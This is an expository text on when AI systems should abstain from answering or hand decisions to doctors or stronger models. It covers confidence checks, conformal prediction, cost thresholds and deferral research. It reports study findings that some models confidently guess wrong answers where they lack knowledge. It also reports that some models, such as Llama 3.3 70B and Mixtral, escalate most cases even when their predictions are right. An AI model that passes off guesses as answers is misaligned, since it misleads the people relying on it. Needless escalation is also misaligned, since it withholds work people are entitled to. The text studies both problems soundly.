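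Another sign is whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combines three measures, each from 0 to 1: agreement among three answers (A), similarity of the answers when the question is reworded (P), and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied documents (C). The program blocks an answer if

1 − (A + P + C) / 3 > 0.55

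This worked badly when two documents contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, tended to pick one document's answer and stick to it, and the program let through 70% of these unsupported answers. The lowest values of A, P and C that Hintsanen reports for such cases are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, which together give a score of 0.54, just under the limit.

The hospital's summary table would cause the same problem, because a language model given only this table may advise against the drug every time. Comparing samples cannot reveal a missing variable, although it can show that a model's answers are random.

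### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a rough confidence score into a set of answers with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose the hospital has 99 past questions with known answers and wants the set to contain the true answer at least 90% of the time. It scores each past question, for example as one minus the probability the model assigned to the true answer, and sorts the scores from low to high. The 90th score is the cutoff. For a new question, the system keeps every answer that scores at or below the cutoff. With *n* past questions and an accepted error rate α, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

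The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the 100 questions, including the new one, are equally likely to arrive in any order. The new question's true answer is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities make the sets larger.

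A set that contains only "the drug helps" gives the system an answer, while one that contains both "helps" and "harms" is a signal to abstain. But the 90% is an average over all questions, so single-answer sets may be right less often. If 40% of questions produce larger sets and those sets contain the true answer 98% of the time, the single answers can be right only about 85% of the time and the overall rate will still be 90%.

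Exchangeability fails when the new questions differ from the old ones, for instance after treatment guidelines change or the language model is replaced. It also fails if an agent keeps revising a proposal until it passes. The stopping rule by Hegazy and colleagues is meant for that case.

The answer key also has to come from outside the hospital's graph, for example from randomized trials, as it does when developers measure F.

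### How often models guess

Models differ greatly in how often they guess when they lack the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model that declines every question it can't answer correctly scores 0%, and one that answers all of those questions wrongly scores 100%.

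The lowest rates in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the rates for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The two October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
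| Gemini 4 Carbon, high (October) | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum (October) | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

Knowing more does not make a model guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore guessed wrong on about 12% of the questions, or 57% of those it did not get right. For LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, that share is only 8%.

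How often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer reliably can have a large effect on a system. Suppose two models can each answer 60% of questions correctly, and one guesses on 4% of the rest while the other guesses on 59%. If every guess is wrong, 97% of the first model's answers are correct, against 72% of the second's.

These rates come from questions about remembered facts and may not carry over to causal questions. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its rate at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. In the tests by Leban and colleagues, the same model wrongly claimed that an effect was identifiable in only about 4% of the cases where it should have abstained. Developers therefore have to measure guessing on the kind of question their system will face.

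### Systems that act on "unknown"

Allowing a model to answer "unknown" does not ensure that it will. When Ranjan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rely on its own knowledge, it chose "unknown" for 2% of the options, and about 10% of its definite judgements were wrong.

In their system, the model writes out its medical reasoning without choosing an answer, then judges each option against that reasoning. If it judges any option "unknown", a program looks up that option's terms in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and the model judges all the question's options again. This raised the share of correct judgements from 92.0% to 96.2%.

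The definitions probably account for only part of the 4.2-point gain. The model had marked 95 of the 3,996 options "unknown", and the second round got 64 of them right, which accounts for 1.6 points. The rest came from options that had already received a definite judgement. The second-round instructions also told the model that exactly one option was correct, which the first-round instructions did not mention. Ranjan and colleagues repeated the second round without definitions on 100 questions and gained only 0.2 points, but a sample of that size would contain only about ten "unknown" verdicts.

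Looking up definitions could help a causal checker when a claim's wording does not match the graph. It would not help when an effect is not identifiable, because definitions cannot supply missing data, such as how severe each patient's illness was.

Hintsanen's system combines an instruction to abstain with the program that blocks poorly supported answers. It withholds an answer if the model abstains or the program blocks it. The test had 50 questions, 10 of them answerable from the documents supplied.

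| Method | Wrongly answered, GPT-4o | Wrongly answered, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 50% |
| Instruction only | 0% | 6% |
| Blocking program only | 18% | 24% |
| Both | 0% | 4% |

Most of the improvement came from the instruction. Adding the program to it made no difference for GPT-4o and prevented one wrong answer by GPT-3.5. The instruction also made GPT-4o refuse one of the ten answerable questions, which the program alone never did.

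Enforcement looked more valuable in a further test of 100 questions with no documents, where the right response was always to abstain. GPT-3.5 abstained as instructed only 62 times, and the blocking program raised this to 100. But without documents, C is zero by definition, so every answer lacks a third of its possible support. The test also cannot measure how many correct answers from memory the program would have blocked, because abstaining was always right. All the models are several generations old, and newer ones may follow such an instruction more reliably.

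A causal checker could replace the blocking program. The ID algorithm could have stopped the hospital's repeated bad advice if the graph had included severity as a hidden cause.

### Methods called "causal abstention"

Some methods with "causal" in their names would not help here because they model how a language model reaches its answer rather than patients or drugs. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, called ABCA. Its causal graph runs from the question to the model's written reasoning to its answer, with a hidden factor for training biases. Several leading models answered "Quasimodo", a character in a novel, when asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is. ABCA has the model consider the question from several angles, such as history and literature, and estimates how far to trust the answer from each. If the answers conflict, it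 abstains and explains the conflict. If they mostly amount to "I don't know", it abstains for lack of knowledge.

*CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph that connects a proposed answer, the model's feedback on it in several languages, and the decision whether to abstain. The method uses the feedback only if it affects the decision more than the answer alone does. With GPT-4o, the full method correctly chose whether to answer or abstain 73.8% of the time on one set of multilingual questions, compared with 72.5% for the best alternative.

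Either method might detect that a language model contains conflicting information about the hospital's drug. ABCA could do so if one of its angles led the model to account for which patients had received the drug. But if the model interprets the summary table the same way from every angle, ABCA finds no conflict and passes on the advice to stop treatment.

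## Handing the decision to a person or a stronger model

When a check returns no verdict, the system can still act on the generator's advice about the drug, or it can pass the case to a reviewer, such as a doctor or a more capable model. The same choice arises when advice passes the check, because some of that advice is wrong too.

### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

Suppose the advice is right with probability p and the reviewer would be right with probability q. A wrong decision costs L, and a review costs c. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Escalating has an expected cost of c + (1 − q)L, because reviewers make mistakes as well. The system should escalate if

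(1 − p)L > c + (1 − q)L

which rearranges to

p < q − c/L

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this threshold for a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one, but the derivation does not require the reviewer to be a machine.

Suppose an error costs 100 units, a review costs 5, and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time. Escalating a case then has an expected cost of 7 units, 5 for the review and 2 for the reviewer's errors, so the system should act only if its confidence is above 1 − 7/100, or 93%. If an accepted answer is right 97.4% of the time, as with a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers, acting has an expected cost of 2.6 units and the system should go ahead. If shared errors lower that figure to 88.4%, the expected cost of acting rises to 11.6 units and the system should escalate.

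A hospital that has not measured how often the model and the checker make the same errors will assume that an accepted answer has a 97.4% chance of being correct, and will act on it. The table shows the effect on 1,000 answers, 80% of them correct, when the checker accepts 95% of the correct ones.

| Policy | Wrong answers acted on | Cases reviewed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 200 | 0 | 20,000 |
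| Review everything | 0 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Act on accepted answers, F = 10% | 20 | 220 | 3,540 |
| Act on accepted answers, F = 50% | 100 | 140 | 10,980 |

If F is 50%, the hospital would do better to drop the check and have doctors review every case. The break-even F is about 29%.

The threshold also rises with the cost of an error. For a reversible database change whose failure costs 20 units, the same review is worthwhile only below 73% confidence. If an error costs 1,000 units, the threshold is 97.5%, so even the answers with 97.4% confidence should go to a reviewer.

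Developers can't calculate p from T and F for cases with no verdict, so they have to measure how often the generator is right in those cases. If it is right 80% of the time, the expected loss is 20 units for acting and 7 for escalating.

### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) restates his rule with a fixed penalty for each refusal. The classifier should answer only if its confidence is at least one minus that penalty, measured as a fraction of the penalty for an error. A penalty of 7 for refusing and 100 for an error gives the same 93% threshold. Because the penalty for refusing never varies, Chow's *reject option* treats the reviewer as equally good on every case.

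*Learning to defer* drops that assumption. Mozannar and Sontag show that, if reviews are free, the system should hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that case. Adding a review cost gives the earlier rule with a separate q for each kind of case. Suppose the system is 90% confident about both an adult and an infant, and the doctor on duty is right about 98% of adults but only 85% of infants. The threshold is 93% for the adult and 80% for the infant, so only the adult's case goes to the doctor.

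To learn where the expert is better, Mozannar and Sontag use past cases that include both the expert's decision and the true answer. They give a neural network one extra output, "defer", beside its ordinary answers, and train it to minimise

−log s(true answer) − 1[expert was right] × log s(defer)

where s is the share of probability that the network gives to an output, and the bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The network defers when "defer" scores highest. They prove that the best possible solution to this training problem makes the same decisions as the ideal rule. Joint training also lets a network with limited capacity concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. A network trained first and connected to the expert later may waste effort on cases that the expert would handle anyway.

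Mozannar and Sontag allow the expert to have information the classifier lacks. This matters for the hospital that never recorded severity, because a doctor can see how ill a patient is, while a stronger model with the same records cannot. When the graph shows that an effect is not identifiable, the case should go to someone who can observe the missing variable, or to a trial.

### Whether language models follow stated costs

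Many agents decide for themselves when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models make that decision. The four main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. The prompt included a statistic showing how reliable a prediction would be, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, saw it again, and chose whether to implement it or escalate.

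DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the statistic to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalates half the time. With no costs in the prompt, this implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. It was above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so according to the fitted line they would escalate most cases even if their predictions were always right. Model size did not explain the differences. A company that swaps one model for another may therefore unintentionally change how many cases reach its staff.

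An escalation threshold can be judged only once the costs of a wrong answer and of escalating are stated. In the next test, the prompt said that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that the reviewer is always right, so the correct threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The table shows how often two models followed this threshold.

| Prompt and setting | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
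|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The rows without costs serve only as a baseline, since the models could not have known the target. In the last row, GPT-5-mini had the costs, the accuracy figure and time to reason, but it still got about one decision in eight wrong, although each decision requires only one multiplication.

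DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fixed the arithmetic by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt and write out the expected cost. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in its training data. When they removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of correct decisions at the four-to-one cost ratio fell to between 48% and 68%.

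Ordinary code can do this arithmetic without training, so a composite system has little reason to leave the comparison to a language model. Estimating p is the hard part, and the models' own estimates were poor. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without the statistic, and the estimate was too high in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some comments.

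### Stronger models as reviewers

A larger model is usually cheaper and faster to consult than a person. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model proposes each step of a task, and a large model takes over any step where the small one is too uncertain. Uncertainty is measured by how low a probability the small model assigned to the words of its own proposed action. Piatrashyn and colleagues used 100 practice games to set the cutoff so that the large model would handle about five steps per game. In ALFWorld, handing over about 15% of steps matched the success rate of the large models on their own (78% to 79%). Handing over steps at random did worse.

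Most of the calls in ALFWorld came late in the game, because the small model grew less certain as it went further down a wrong path. Late calls are tolerable in a game with 50 moves, but in medicine they may come too late to help. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposes a rule that considers the effect of waiting. At each step, the program estimates how the patient would fare in the long run if the expert took over now, compared with one step later or not at all. It hands over if waiting is sufficiently likely to be worse by more than the cost of the expert's time. A patient who is stable on pills may then see a doctor before the pills stop working.

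Shaikh measured how often a stronger model solves tasks that a weaker one fails. A coding model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3% of 257 programming tasks, and a related model with 7 billion solved 80.9%. The larger model's error rate was 19% overall but 44% on the tasks that the smaller one failed (43 of 97). The q in the cost rule therefore has to be the reviewer's error rate on escalated cases, which are harder than average. If the hospital's reviewer is wrong about 10% of those cases instead of 2%, the threshold falls from 93% to 85%, and the system should act on the 88.4% answers instead of escalating them.

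In the same test, the small model could stop partway through a program and hand over to the large model. The system escalated 37% of tasks, on average after 29% of the program, and solved 74.7% of all tasks while generating slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone. A system that let the small model finish first needed 41% more tokens than the small model alone to reach 75%. These counts weight tokens from both models equally, but the large model has almost five times as many parameters, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in tokens.

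Confident mistakes limit any scheme that escalates cases when the system is uncertain. In a simulation, Shaikh gave some of the failing cases the same signals as successful ones. As the share of disguised failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. Errors shared by the generator and checker would have the same effect, reducing escalations when more are needed. A falling escalation rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the system has improved.

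A system can correct the reviewer's answer before using it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts may be worth paying for only if a program subtracts the bias. The paper's method learns such corrections while it decides which experts to consult. On four streams of test data, it had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the experts' answers as given.

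### When reviewers are scarce

A doctor can review only so many cases, so a new one may have to wait. Suppose a review takes an hour and each hour of delay adds 1 unit of loss. If five cases are already ahead of a new one, the loss from reviewing it rises from 5 units to 10, and the threshold for acting without review drops from 93% to 88%. The system should then act on its 88.4% answers, which it would escalate if the queue were empty. Escalating a case also delays every case that arrives after it, which lowers the threshold further.

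The program in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected penalty for a wrong answer with the penalty for a review plus all the future delay the review would cause. In the main tests, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a review, which would give a confidence threshold of 75% if reviews were instant. But each waiting question adds a penalty of 0.03 per round, and the experts finish one in only 35% of rounds, so the threshold is at most 69% when the queue is empty and falls as the queue grows.

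Escalation also provides data for later decisions, because the system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If early results make one kind of answer look better than it is, the system stops escalating that kind and never receives the reviews that would correct the mistake. To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues use a program that estimates an answer's accuracy near the lowest value consistent with the evidence until enough reviews have come in, so it keeps sending such answers to the experts when the queue allows.

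The tests used two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical questions. Small Qwen models answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as the confidence score. On the mathematics sets, a program that treated this score as the probability of a correct answer did about as well as the main method. On the medical questions, the score carried almost no information about whether an answer was right. When all 20 answers agreed, they were right 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller. Over 100,000 medical questions, this program incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of the method.

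### When the doctor knows something the records do not

Comparing a machine with a doctor is harder when the only evidence is records of the doctor's decisions. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives an example of how the comparison can go wrong. Among patients who look identical in the records, half have a hidden trait. Treating a patient who has the trait brings 2 units of benefit, and not treating a patient who lacks it brings 1. The other two choices bring no benefit. Doctors can see signs of the trait and choose correctly 80% of the time.

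The doctors' average benefit is 0.8 × (2 + 1)/2, or 1.2 units. If a machine treated everyone, the average would be 1.0. But 80% of the patients whom doctors treated had the trait, so treated patients in the records gained 1.6 on average. A program that uses this figure to predict the result of treating everyone wrongly ranks that policy above the doctors' decisions and replaces them with it.

Gao and Yin's method adds a sensitivity model. Its limit here is 4, because the trait raises or lowers the odds of treatment by a factor of 4. The program then calculates that the average benefit of treating everyone could be as low as 1.0. The doctors' 1.2 is higher, so the program leaves these cases to them. In general, the program learns a rule for treating patients together with a rule for sending them to a person or the machine, and it chooses the pair with the best worst case. If the limit is right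 and there are enough records, a negative estimate of the worst-case difference in harm guarantees an improvement over the comparison policy.

This caution can mean missing a better treatment policy, as in the hospital drug example. The doctors achieve an overall recovery rate of 65%. Without severity in the records, and with the same limit of 4, the worst-case recovery rate is 36% if everyone gets the drug and 45% if no one does. Both are below 65%, so the program would leave every case to the doctors. That avoids stopping the drug, which would lower recovery to 60%, but it also forgoes giving the drug to everyone, which would raise recovery to 70%. The doctors know how ill each patient is, but they do not use that knowledge to choose the better treatment.

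Gao and Yin mostly assume in their experiments that people use their extra knowledge well. In tests based on loan applications and on a large stroke trial, they simulated three decision-makers, one of whom had substantially more hidden information. Their method did best when the assumed limits matched the simulation, and a version that chose among the three people did better still. Limits that were too loose reduced the gain but did not remove it. In a purely artificial test, no method improved on the baseline when the limits were much too tight. Gao and Yin also used labels from five real annotators, who judged whether sentences were scientific. The method again performed best over a wide range of limits, although Gao and Yin created the hidden confounding by deleting selected records.

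### What the reviewer sees

So far, q has been a fixed property of the reviewer, but the way a system presents a case can change it. In an experiment by Bondi and colleagues (2022), cited in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025), people looked for animals in camera-trap photos. The combined system's performance depended on how the AI told them that it had deferred.

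One danger is *over-reliance*, in which the reviewer adopts the system's advice without examining it. Suppose a doctor does this in a share r of cases and is otherwise wrong 2% of the time. For advice that is right 88.4% of the time, the doctor's error rate is

r × 11.6% + (1 − r) × 2%

If r is 50%, the error rate is 6.8%. Each escalated case costs 5 + 6.8 = 11.8 units, slightly more than the 11.6 for acting without review. When r is above 48%, the review costs the hospital more than it saves, though the hospital's records will still show that a doctor approved each decision.

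A heavy workload can do similar damage. In the tests by Saketos and colleagues, the experts are always right, however long the queue. If a hurried doctor's error rate rose from 2% to 8%, the threshold would fall from 93% to 87%, so sending more cases would make each review less useful. The hospital can estimate both r and the effect of workload by mixing in cases whose answers it knows, some of them with wrong advice attached, and comparing the doctors' error rates on quiet and busy days.

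A useful case file lets the doctor judge the question without relying on the generator's argument. For the drug, it would include the question, the translated claim (including whether the program interpreted "lowers" as an effect or an association), the graph, and recovery rates for each recorded group. It would also state how strong hidden confounding would have to be to change the verdict, and why the check was inconclusive. A reason such as "nobody recorded severity" is more useful than "confidence 62%" because the doctor then knows what to look for at the bedside.

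Joshi and colleagues also divide the uncertainty by source. A doctor's experience may reduce uncertainty that comes from a poor model, perhaps because it has seen few similar patients. Uncertainty that comes from chance in how patients respond will remain after any review, so escalating for that reason alone gains little.

Shaikh recommends that a handover to another model include the partial reasoning, tool-call results and evidence found so far, all as text. The reasoning can help a human reviewer, but it can also mislead them because it can be persuasive and wrong. The hospital could ask doctors to record a provisional answer before they open the generator's advice. This takes more of their time, which raises c, but it should lower r.

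### What happens during the wait

Waiting also has consequences. An hour's delay in adding a database index adds a few milliseconds to each query during that hour, but a severely ill patient may be harmed far more by an hour without treatment. If the expected harm from delay is d, the threshold becomes q − (c + d)/L. With d at 3 units, the hospital's threshold falls from 93% to 90%.

The designers therefore have to choose, for each kind of action, what the system does until the reviewer answers. It can leave things as they are, take a smaller, reversible step, or collect information the reviewer will need, such as how severe the patient's illness is. Leaving things as they are might mean continuing the patient's current treatment, which still needs its own safety check.

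If a time limit lets the system go ahead whenever nobody replies within an hour, then on a busy day it acts on 88.4% answers that it had judged too risky. A late approval can also be out of date, for example if a new allergy was added to the patient's record before the doctor agreed, so the system should run the check again before it acts. As with confirmations in LeanGuard, each approval should cover only one exact proposal.

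### Measuring whether escalation helps

The usual way to evaluate a system that escalates is to plot its error rate against its *coverage*, the share of cases it handles alone. Suppose 1,000 cases fall into four groups with accurate confidence estimates: 400 at 99%, 300 at 96%, 200 at 90% and 100 at 60%. The system can handle the most confident groups and escalate the rest at 7 units each.

| Groups handled alone | Coverage | Error rate on those cases | Total cost |
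|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | n/a | 7,000 |
| 99% | 40% | 1.0% | 4,600 |
| 99% and 96% | 70% | 2.3% | 3,700 |
| 99%, 96% and 90% | 90% | 4.0% | 4,300 |
| All | 100% | 7.6% | 7,600 |

With the costs included, the best coverage is 70%, at the 93% threshold. Based on error rate alone, the lowest coverage would be best. A curve like this also allows a fair comparison between two systems, because either can lower its error rate just by escalating more.

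Palomba and colleagues measure what the reviewers contributed, which the curve does not show. They treat escalation as an intervention and ask how much more often deferred cases end correctly because a person decided them. If the system records its own answer even when it escalates, this effect is the reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases minus the system's accuracy on the same cases. The improvement in overall accuracy understates the effect. If reviewers handle 10% of cases and are 20 points more accurate than the system on them, overall accuracy rises by only 2 points.

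They applied the measure to seven deferral methods and five datasets, and reported the most accurate method for each dataset. When people decided the 10% of cases that the method ranked as most suitable for them, they were 26.5 points more accurate than the model on a set of everyday images and 29.5 points more accurate on hate speech. Deferral showed no clear benefit for classifying galaxies. The model did better than people when they took more than about 30% of cases, and any gain from deferring fewer was too uncertain to confirm.

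An average gain can also hide differences between groups. On a set of chest X-rays with 20% of cases deferred, human decisions improved accuracy by 26 points for male patients. The gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

When the system's answers to deferred cases are unavailable, as they may be to an outside auditor, Palomba and colleagues compare cases just on either side of the cutoff, a method called *regression discontinuity*. Cases at 92.9% and 93.1% confidence should be nearly alike, except that a doctor decides the first and the system decides the second. Any jump in accuracy at the cutoff estimates the effect of escalating cases there, provided that nothing else would abruptly change the doctors' or the system's accuracy at that point.

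The hospital can use the size of the jump to check whether it has set its cutoff correctly. At the ideal cutoff, q − p equals c/L, so doctors should be 5 points more accurate than the system. If the jump is larger, the hospital should escalate more cases, and if it is smaller, fewer. On real data, many of Palomba and colleagues' estimates at the cutoff were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, which they attribute partly to small test sets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 98% and 93%, the hospital would need about 270 cases close to the cutoff on each side.
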